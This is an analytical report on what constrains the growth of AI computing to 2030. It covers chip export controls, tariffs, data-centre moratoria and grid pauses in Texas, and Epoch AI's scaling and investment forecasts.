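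But much of this growth relied on foreign parts. An examination of the 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips but had to return to Nvidia, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. China set out to make its own chips years before 2022, so it would have expanded production even without the controls, though perhaps more slowly.

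The protected Chinese market matters less while Huawei can't make enough chips to supply it. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said the company doesn't "have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China." More customers can't raise output this year if there is no memory for the chips, but their money can pay for new factories. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites a Financial Times report that three fabs being built for Huawei would together produce more than SMIC does now on comparable lines.

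Chip scarcity gives Chinese labs a reason to save compute, but the small gap between their models and American ones is poor evidence that scarcity made their methods better. The Institute for Progress estimates that the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind, despite a 16-fold American lead in training compute. It estimates that the compute lead alone would put them about 13 months behind, and that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, closes roughly half of that gap (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). American labs can also use any efficient method that a Chinese lab publishes, and they have more chips to use it on.

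The evidence suggests that export controls hold back China's compute this decade, and it is strongest for the controls on chipmaking tools and memory. Lifting only the limits on chip sales might change less than either side expects, because the Chinese government would still decide how many foreign chips its companies may buy.

### When a refused chip finds another buyer

Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In such a market, when Nvidia can't sell a chip to China, it sells the chip elsewhere or uses the same memory and packaging for another product. In the quarter ending in July 2025, it sold no H20 chips in China but sold about $650 million worth to a customer in another country.

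If memory is the binding constraint on chip production, refusing to sell chips to China can slightly raise the world's total computing power. Three million H200s would need 423 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), at 141 gigabytes each. The same amount would equip about 1.5 million of Nvidia's newer B300s, which have 279 gigabytes each. Each B300 counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so the same memory could supply 3 million H100e in China or 3.8 million elsewhere.

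The controls do reduce the total in some circumstances:

- **Chips made for one market.** Few buyers outside China wanted the H20, which is why Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion and could redirect only part of its stock.
- **Spare factory capacity.** In a slump, a lost Chinese order would mean a chip that nobody makes.
- **Shortage of power elsewhere.** China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres, compared with 56 in the United States, by the count of Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, and it has electricity to spare. If American sites can't power all their chips, some of those refused to China will sit in a warehouse.
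- **Investment.** Chinese buyers could have signed long-term contracts that persuaded TSMC or the memory makers to build more fabs. This loss would only show up two or three years later.
- **China's own factories.** The controls on tools prevent production that no other country automatically replaces.

Lost production in China's own factories is probably the largest loss of compute from the controls at present, but it is still modest. If Huawei could have made five times as much compute in 2026 without the controls, the additional 3.5 million H100e would equal 15% of Nvidia's output, or about as much as the world's yearly additions grow in two months. If Huawei used foreign HBM, part of that gain would be offset by a loss of compute for other buyers, because Nvidia currently gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte of memory.

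### Tariffs

In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200. He exempted chips for US data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, the public sector, and most consumer and industrial products.

The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States. An H200 for a Chinese customer comes from Taiwan and enters the country for testing, and the importer pays the tariff before sending it on. In effect the government takes a quarter of the sale, which it couldn't do by taxing exports because the US Constitution forbids that. With so few H200s going to China, the arrangement can't have raised much money.

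Under these exemptions, the accelerators for a one-gigawatt American site cost nothing extra. When it announced the tariff, however, the White House said that a broader one might follow. Suppose a 25% tariff applied to all the servers and network equipment in a $50 billion Rubin site, and that these are all imported and make up 65% of the cost, as they do of Alphabet's spending:

$50 billion × 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ $8.1 billion

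The tariff would raise the site's cost by 16%. Financed over five years at 10% interest, it would add about $2.1 billion a year, almost three times the site's electricity bill. The tariff would cancel out about seven months of improvement in performance per dollar. Tariffs on building materials matter much less. If a fifth of the remaining $17.5 billion were spent on imported metal and electrical equipment, a 25% tariff on those imports would add $0.9 billion, or less than 2%.

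A broad chip tariff would probably cost less in practice, because a January 2026 trade agreement lets Taiwanese companies that build American fabs import a certain quantity of chips duty-free. A site outside the United States would pay no American tariff. The $8.1 billion saved would more than pay for the site's own power plant, so a broad tariff could push developers to build in any foreign country for which they could get an export licence.

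## How restrictions on data centres slow or move building

Tariffs and export rules affect a data centre's chips, but state and local governments decide whether to allow its construction. In 2026 many began to refuse or postpone data centres. In a May Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans disapproved of data centres in their own communities, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026).

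The restrictions act on different stages of a project, and developers have different ways of dealing with them.

| What the restriction acts on | How it delays computing | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | Nobody may build on the site | Choose another county or state |
| Grid access | The building gets no electricity, or gets it late | Generate power on site or use another grid |
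| Electricity tariffs (what utilities charge) | The developer must first pay for lines and accept a long contract | Pay |
| Water and air permits | Construction can't begin, or the generators can't run | Change the cooling or the generators, or wait |
| Running AI systems | The chips are ready but may not do certain work | Give them other work |

Land-use disputes can end a project. Quality Technology Services had planned for years to build on 2,100 acres near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia. It dropped the plan in July 2026 after protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global (2026). On July 14 New York halted construction of large data centres for up to a year, the first state to do so. Lawmakers in 14 other states considered bills to ban or delay construction, but by July six of the bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another.

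### The two pauses in Texas

Texas has about a quarter of the AI construction planned in the United States, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). In November 2025 its governor, Greg Abbott, called the state the epicentre of AI development, but on August 3, 2026, he ordered the grid operator ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to audit all data centres waiting for a connection and to approve none until the audit was finished. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reports that developers would have to disclose their power and water use, tax breaks, owners and plans to protect neighbours. Only 28 of 377 companies had replied to an earlier survey about power and water, according to *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (Jacobs).

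The order came four days before an important deadline in Batch Zero, a study ERCOT had just adopted for projects of 75 megawatts or more. ERCOT's engineers would assess all the qualified projects together, divide the available grid capacity among them and work out which new lines to build. The final plan was due in autumn 2027, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most developers had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24. For a one-gigawatt site, that comes to $50 million. ERCOT was to tell developers on August 7 how it had classified their projects, but it postponed this, so they and their lenders didn't know how the study would treat their sites. It released the provisional classes in September.

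The pause has large exemptions. It doesn't apply to data centres that generate their own power without a grid connection, or to those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso. ERCOT initially said it had to verify every large data centre project before the site could start drawing power, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. But a week later, Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reported that sites already approved and under construction were exempt. Sites between 25 and 75 megawatts had to answer questions but could go ahead. That left about 300 large data centres facing possible delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

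A developer could avoid the grid pause by installing gas turbines, but these need an air permit. On September 21 Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits to data centres as well. The agency still issued some construction permits. After two campaign groups noticed this in October, it suspended them, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

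Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a stricter moratorium. Ten days later, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts, and by November 16 the agency was issuing permits again. One permit went to SpaceX for its $24 billion project at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

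Many people took this to mean that the whole freeze had ended, but National Law Review found no sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT must report its findings by December 10, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later. It has plenty of information this time, since by early November it had received replies from 93% of the 465 projects it questioned.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and wants to block all new approvals until lawmakers pass protections for residents, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). John Hall, who heads the Houston Advanced Research Center, told Texas Public Radio that she can largely extend the moratorium on her own authority. Hinojosa doubts that she can stop projects the state has already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.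 Republicans will still control the state Senate, but a majority of senators have signed a bill that would set new rules on cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax breaks from September 2027.

The legislature has 140 days to agree. If it fails, the moratorium could last much longer, because the next regular session isn't until 2029. A deal with the industry may also have become harder. According to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*, the bank TD Cowen expects the return of permits under Abbott to put more pressure on Hinojosa to take a firm stand.

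The grid pause has lasted about four months so far. A one-gigawatt site with its chips already installed would waste about $2.1 billion of hardware and buildings by waiting that long. Most projects in the queue are far from that stage, so a short pause costs them little. A moratorium of a year or more would be much more serious because it would delay the grid study and everything that depends on it.

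### Bills, neighbours and the case for speed

A utility that builds lines for a data centre may pass part of the cost on to its other customers. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), said the cost of such improvements "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility."

Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines for one data centre and recovers $50 million a year from all its customers in proportion to their electricity use. If the data centre uses a fifth of the electricity, it pays $10 million a year. The other customers pay $40 million a year, or $100 each if there are 400,000 of them. If the data centre closes after five years, the other customers have to pay the full $50 million a year, or $125 each.

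In November, Texas regulators proposed a standard contract for large electricity customers that would prevent most of this. Each customer would pay the full cost of its connection and make non-refundable contributions to the transmission equipment it needs. It would also owe a minimum charge based on the peak demand in its contract, even if it used less. The public can comment until December 14.

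Virginia also makes hyperscalers pay for transmission lines that only they need, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The article attributes a 76% rise in residents' bills in the state to one data centre, which seems too much for a single site. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy claims that Meta's payments for power at Hyperion will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Entergy profits from selling that power, so its estimate also needs independent checking.

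Rules like these are a bigger problem for speculators, but they should barely slow a serious developer. Even the full $500 million in the example is less than 2% of the cost of a $32 billion site.

But charging the developer for power lines doesn't address neighbours' worries about noise, bright lights and water use. One project used about 110 million litres over 15 months before neighbours noticed low water pressure. Residents also question what their region gets in return. Running a data centre takes far fewer workers than building one, and Texas gives developers tax breaks worth about $1 billion a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

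The exemption for self-powered sites protects the grid but can leave neighbours worse off, because it encourages developers to put gas plants next to homes. Tom's Hardware reports that 59 turbines without permits at Colossus 2 released thousands of tons of pollutants in mostly Black communities.

Developers argue that fast permits for on-site power also help ratepayers. Fermi America (2025), which is developing an 11-gigawatt campus near Amarillo, says its first 6 gigawatts of gas power will keep the same amount of demand off the public grid. It also presents computing power as a matter of national security. The Trump administration also treats data centres as a national priority, according to The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026). Trump has said communities opposing them "want to end up being backwards and poor."

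The ratepayer argument is sound if the site pays for its own power, but it doesn't justify skipping a pollution review. The national argument depends on whether refused projects are built elsewhere. After the Texas election, Trump said he would work with states that want data centres, and the industry's Data Center Coalition said its members would keep building, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). If they can build in other states, local refusals reduce the country's computing power much less than the value of the blocked projects suggests.

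### Counting blocked projects

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition.

| Period | Projects | Value blocked or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to early 2025 | not given | $64 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | not given | $98 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

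Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a company that does AI research and tests AI systems for weaknesses, according to Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* (2026). It sells its detailed reports, including one priced at $2,500 (Data Center Watch, 2025), so it benefits when opposition to data centres looks important. The public summary of Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) doesn't explain how it values projects or how long a delay must be to count.

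The totals look larger because they include delayed projects as well as blocked ones. In the earliest count, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, blocked projects accounted for only $18 billion, or 28%. If the share was the same in the first half of 2026, about $56 billion of the $198 billion total was blocked. That would pay for one to two gigawatts at $32 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, or more if the project values exclude chips.

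Other counts also suggest delays are much more common than cancellations. The analysis firm Sightline Climate had only nine cancelled projects in its database in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, though late equipment or grid connections can cause delays as easily as protests can.

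Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images to see when construction begins, which is more useful for estimating future capacity than a list of disputed projects. American developers started 11.7 gigawatts of data centres in the second quarter of 2026 and 8.4 in the third, a fall of 28%. New York's halt and the Texas pause both began in the third quarter, but they may not explain the fall. Third-quarter starts were still 55% higher than a year earlier, and October was the second-busiest month on record, with 4.6 gigawatts. One of October's largest new buildings, at 450 megawatts, was started in Abilene, Texas, while both pauses were still in force. Cleanview sells this data too, but its method is easier to check than a list of disputed projects.

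None of these counts measures how many blocked projects moved elsewhere. The pace of new construction more than doubled in the year to spring 2026, even as opposition groups multiplied, which suggests that many companies found other sites. Some of the refused applications may also have duplicated others for the same data centre.

Moving a project to another site still delays it, because the developer has to start again with a new utility and new permits. Good sites are also scarce. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026) reports that only 1.4% of capacity was vacant in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, and that customers had already leased 80% of the capacity under construction there.

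The moratoria could have a much larger effect in future. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause, and these states hold 41% of planned American capacity. Developers started building 38 gigawatts in the past twelve months. At that pace, if all nine states stopped new projects for a year and none of the projects moved elsewhere, the country would lose about 16 gigawatts of starts.

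The loss would take time to affect computing capacity, because most of the pledges affect projects that haven't started construction. Developers already have 58 gigawatts under construction, which would cover the growth SemiAnalysis expects for all of 2027 and about two thirds of 2028.

### When AI companies pause their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns, and there were calls for the whole industry to pace the development of new models. Such pauses limit what companies do with chips they already have. If customers are waiting, a lab can use the chips for inference instead, so total chip use may hardly fall.

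Anthropic's accounts show that serving customers made up about 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that most of the rest went on training and research. If a lab with the same mix paused all computing except serving customers for two weeks and left those chips idle, it would lose slightly less than 3% of a year's compute.

A short pause also gives a lab little reason to order fewer chips, especially if it must pay for most of its contracted capacity anyway, as Anthropic must. Chips were still scarce in November, so any effect of the pauses was too small to end the shortage.

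A lasting limit on training would have a larger effect. If every lab split its computing between customers and other uses as Anthropic does, and had to halve the other uses, the labs' total need for compute would fall by about 37%, unless customers used the freed chips. The labs would probably cut orders for later years first, because they have already committed to much of the capacity due in 2027.

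## The case that growth can continue to 2030

Some researchers conclude that no single limit will stop the growth of AI computing this decade, because developers can often find alternatives. A developer blocked by a moratorium can often build in another state, and one without a grid connection can buy generators. Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* was the first to set out this view in full.

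The study asked whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. Mobile phone use only doubled each year at its fastest, and solar capacity grew 1.5-fold. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so six more years of the trend would give:

5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Epoch AI then estimated how large a training run each of four limits would allow in 2030, giving ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time.

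| Limit | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | no fixed supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

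Epoch AI's 2024 report "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The four limits it examined were power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency. They did not include whether anyone would pay for such a run.

### How the study estimated power and chips

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, including servers and cooling, they needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

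27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

The study rounds this to 6. On the supply side, it assumes that American data centre capacity grows 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to about 90 in 2030. Other computing takes 60 of those, which leaves 30 for AI. If the largest company has a third of that and uses 80% of its share for training, one training run can use about 8 gigawatts.

Few campuses could supply that much, so the developer would have to link several. Each site would process part of the data and exchange its results with the others after every batch. On an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, signals would take about 0.11 seconds per exchange, which is short enough that link capacity matters more. With one large network switch per site, each exchange for a model with 16 trillion weights would take five seconds and limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Dozens of faster switches working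 in parallel would allow a run at least ten times as large.

For chips, the study assumes that a run lasts six months and reaches 40% of peak speed:

16 million H100e × 2 × 10¹⁵ per second × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

If one lab can get about a fifth of the world's chips, the world needs up to 100 million H100e. Epoch AI expected factories to supply more. It assumed that the number of AI dies would grow 30 to 100% a year, in line with growth in packaging and HBM, and that each generation would be faster. In its median case, a single run could use 100 million H100e and reach 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

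Both supply estimates now look cautious. The industry had sold 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will pass 100 million during 2027. The study's central case for power adds 50 gigawatts of American data centres in six years, while SemiAnalysis expects 21 gigawatts in 2026 alone. The 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, already have about 20 gigawatts of capacity, including cooling.

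The study was less accurate about where shortages would appear. It calculated that the H100s made in 2024 would take only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre wafers, so it did not predict that wafers would be the main limit. By January 2026 TSMC was calling wafers the main bottleneck for AI.

### Data and latency

Developers usually increase a model's size and its training data together. A common rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, calls for 20 tokens per weight, and training takes about 6 FLOP per weight and token. The public web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a model with 25 trillion weights:

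6 × (25 × 10¹²) × (500 × 10¹²) = 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Web text alone would therefore be too little for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that images and video could triple the supply of data. Models can also write training data for other models, which works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Producing this data might take as much compute as the training itself, so a shortage of text could increase the demand for chips. A lab that ran out of data could still use its chips to serve customers.

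Latency sets a limit because a model must finish one batch of data before it starts the next, and the data must pass through the model's layers in order. Suppose each layer takes at least 0.12 milliseconds per batch and a batch holds 60 million tokens. A model with 700 trillion weights would have about 900 layers and need about 230 million batches:

0.12 milliseconds × 900 × 230 million ≈ 25 million seconds

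That is between nine and ten months for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Communication between servers adds delay, but even the low end of the study's range is 15 times the size of the run in question.

### Two later forecasts

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, reached a similar conclusion. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. A thousandfold increase over Grok 4 would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than twice the figure in the earlier study. The hardware would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of American GDP.

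The forecast assumes that investment keeps growing, and it extends current trends unless there is a clear reason to expect a break. Its three plausible reasons for a break are a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI systems that automate much of AI research, which could speed up growth.

Training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips because they started from a small share of it. Epoch AI estimated that a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was under way. If runs grow four- to fivefold a year without getting longer, and the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, one run would reach 26% of the stock between 2029 and 2031. The 2024 study's central estimate of the largest share one company could devote to a run is also 26%, with a range of 16 to 40%. Once runs reached the actual maximum, they could grow only as fast as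 the stock.

Pilz and colleagues collected data on more than 500 AI supercomputers and found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months. On that trend, the leading system of 2030 would have 2 million chips, draw 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, or about $22 billion per gigawatt. If hardware makes up 65% of a site's cost, the same share as in Alphabet's spending, New Carlisle's hardware cost about $21 billion per gigawatt. Rubin hardware would cost about $32 billion per gigawatt, which would raise the cost of a 9-gigawatt system to about $290 billion.

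That several forecasts arrive at $200 billion is weak confirmation, since they all extend much the same trends.

### Records for a single site

Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The trend rests on only ten observations. When the researchers randomly varied the data within its likely errors, most results fell between 2.3- and 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI also reports that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months and rose from 237 megawatts in August 2024 to 946 in June 2026.

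By the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 had grown to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. Extrapolating the computing trend to that date gives about 1.45 million H100e.

The sites planned for the next two years would fall behind both trends. Meta's Hyperion should hold 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, about 30% less than the trend implies. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest site on the list by power, to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. The record would exceed 4,000 megawatts by then if it kept doubling every ten months. The planned increase from Colossus 2's present size is only about 1.5-fold a year.

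However, the list includes only projects already under construction, and the largest sites have taken less than two years to build. A company could still start a bigger one in time for 2028.

The training run in the 2024 study needs 16 million H100e. If the computing capacity of the largest site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, one site will have that many in late 2028. If the site's electricity supply grows only 1.5-fold a year and chips become 1.3 times as efficient each year, it will take until the middle of 2030, which leaves just enough time to finish a six-month run by the end of that year. Linking several sites would allow the run to start sooner.

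### Sites that opened late

In late 2025 Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed five American sites due to reach one gigawatt, including cooling, in 2026. The later figures mostly cover IT power, so the comparison below multiplies them by 1.2, the factor Epoch AI's researchers normally use for the largest cloud companies.

| Site | Expected to reach 1 gigawatt | What happened |
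|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | reached by late March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | reached by mid-June |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville (Georgia) | March 2026 | about 0.76 gigawatts in late November |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | about 0.81 gigawatts in late November |
| OpenAI, Abilene | July 2026 | about 1 gigawatt in November |

All five missed their dates, by two months to more than eight months. Revised estimates may explain some of the gap, since one in five of the power figures is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. Another site, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, was due to have 990,000 H100e by mid-November. It was not among the five largest sites at the end of the month, so it had less than 769,000.

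If every site opens six months late, the record at any given date is only about 55% of what the plans implied, but the growth rate stays the same unless the delays get longer.

### The largest training runs

Much less is known about training runs than about buildings, because labs rarely publish how much compute they use. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and in June 2026 its training run was still the largest listed by *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes public data on AI models.

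| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4.5 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 3 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | 6 × 10²⁵ |

Grok 4's training compute was above the fourfold trend when the model came out. By November 2026 the trend implied a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but no public estimate is that large. A lab may have trained such a model without outsiders being able to estimate its compute. But newer models don't always use larger runs. GPT-5 used about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4, and less than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5.

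A single site has enough chips for a training run larger than any known so far. At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about twelve days. In six months it could complete one almost 40 times the size of Grok 4's. In practice, three companies share the site, and labs also use their chips to run experiments and serve customers. The compute of the largest run therefore depends on how labs divide their chips as well as on how many they can get.

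### Why shortages attract new supply

The economic argument for continued growth is that a shortage raises the price of an input, which gives people a reason to produce more of it or use less. This works especially well when the scarce input is a small part of the total cost, as Patel argues about electricity.

Epoch AI had already made a similar calculation in its study. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2024 and needed 1.7 kilowatts of generating capacity. Building that much gas power with carbon capture would cost about $4,000, and the electricity for a nine-month run would cost another $2,000. An AI company that paid for all its own power stations would therefore spend about 20% more than on chips alone. The study projected that this extra spending would rise to 40% of the chip cost by 2030, because chips become cheaper faster than they become more energy-efficient, so each dollar spent on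 chips needs more power.

High prices have already led memory makers to shift wafers from phones and PCs to AI, and have brought more engine makers into the market for on-site power. Labs can also use fewer chips and train for longer.

This argument is strong on whether supply will grow, but weaker on how soon. A fab built in response to a price rise today can't be ready before 2028, and until then the higher price mostly affects who gets the existing supply.

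### Feasible is not the same as likely

Epoch AI's study estimated that a cluster for the 2030 run would cost about $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted twice as long, and left open whether companies would pay. It suggested that investors might be convinced if a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI's annualised revenue from all its products passed $25 billion six months after GPT-5's release. The $200 billion also looks less extraordinary now that Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion this year. American investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

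A 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run by 2030 could remain feasible even if spending levelled off. Suppose hyperscaler capex stays nearly flat after 2027, in line with the analysts' consensus, and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute as the year before. Starting from sales of about 34 million H100e in 2026, the world's stock would still reach about 300 million H100e by the end of 2029, three times the 2024 study's estimate of what the run required. Growth in total compute would have slowed sharply by then. The case for the run is therefore much stronger than the case that the industry can keep adding 2.5 times as much compute each year, which would require capex of about $10 trillion.

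Announced projects are also poor evidence of what companies will build. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and that half of those will reach their planned power, so only about 25% of the planned total will ever be used. This is a forecast, and it covers many projects at an earlier stage than those on Epoch AI's list, but it is a good reason to discount announcements.

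Several limits can tighten at once, which is a harder problem for the optimistic view. The remedy for one shortage often adds to another. For example, putting less memory on each accelerator lets the same memory supply equip more accelerators, but it requires more processors, packaging and electricity, so most of the gain disappears when these are scarce too.

The limits also share causes. If investors lost confidence, orders for chips, power stations and fabs would all fall. The 2024 study allows for this by giving growth in chip production and growth in data centre power a correlation of 0.5, since the same investment pays for both. Correlation makes it more likely that all the limits will permit a large training run. If four limits each had an 80% chance of permitting one, the chance that all four would is 41% if they are independent and 80% if they are perfectly correlated. But correlation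 also makes the bad outcomes worse, because no input is then plentiful enough to make up for shortages of the others.

The study's model also appears to contain a mistake on this point. It assumes that labs will train for longer when power or chips are scarce, but it correlates run length positively with the growth of both, so long runs tend to coincide with plentiful supply. Correcting this would raise the low end and lower the high end of the ranges for power and chips, which slightly strengthens the case that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is feasible.

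## The case that growth will slow gradually

AI compute could keep growing past 2030, but by a smaller factor each year. Epoch AI, whose researchers made the most detailed case for continued growth, has also published two arguments for this kind of slowdown, neither of which implies a sudden stop. The first is that it takes longer to find out whether larger projects pay off, and the second is that the leading labs can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips.

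### Why larger projects take longer

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI reasoned that investors would not pay for a huge increase in compute all at once. The second phase of Colossus required nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousand times as much hardware would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to fund growth in steps of about tenfold, checking the revenue from each step before paying for the next, so that a disappointing $100 billion step would lose them $100 billion rather than $10 trillion.

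Each step also takes longer than the last, because a larger order requires things that nobody has built yet.

| What the lab has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time | Why it takes this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 | Cloud companies take bookings a few days ahead |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months | Delivery takes tens of weeks |
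| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Construction |
| Build a very large data centre or power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Sites of a gigawatt or more open in phases |
| Have a fab upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years | ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive |
| Have a new fab built | $300 billion | 4–5 years | About 3 years of construction, plus permits |

From $3 billion to $300 billion, which is two tenfold steps, the lead time rises from about 1.5 years to 4.5. It rises more slowly lower down the ladder, and Epoch AI uses an average of about one year for each tenfold increase. (Later in the same essay it gives eight months.)

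### A trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 or 2035

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach a trillion dollars in late 2030:

ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years

With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects the trillion-dollar cluster around 2035. A simple model comes close to this date. It assumes that OpenAI grows in 2.2-fold rounds from mid-2025, finishing each round before starting the next. The first round takes a year. If each tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time, each round takes about 0.34 years longer than the one before (log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 0.34).

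| Round | Compute afterwards | Length in years | Finished | Finished if every round took a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 billion | 1.0 | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| 2 | $73 billion | 1.3 | late 2027 | mid-2027 |
| 3 | $160 billion | 1.7 | mid-2029 | mid-2028 |
| 4 | $350 billion | 2.0 | mid-2031 | mid-2029 |
| 5 | $770 billion | 2.4 | late 2033 | mid-2030 |
| 6 | $1,700 billion | 2.7 | mid-2036 | mid-2031 |

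In this model, OpenAI passes a trillion dollars in late 2034, a third of the way through the sixth round. Growth never stops, but by the fifth round it has fallen from 2.2-fold a year to about 1.4-fold. The 2034 date depends heavily on how much each tenfold increase adds to the lead time. OpenAI reaches a trillion dollars in mid-2033 if each increase adds eight months instead of a year, and in early 2032 if it adds four months.

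### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's spending sped up instead. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). That is roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Growth of 2.2-fold would have meant about $35 billion. (The 2.2 was itself a growth rate of spending, from $6 billion to $13 billion. The number of H100e grew faster, because chips were improving.)

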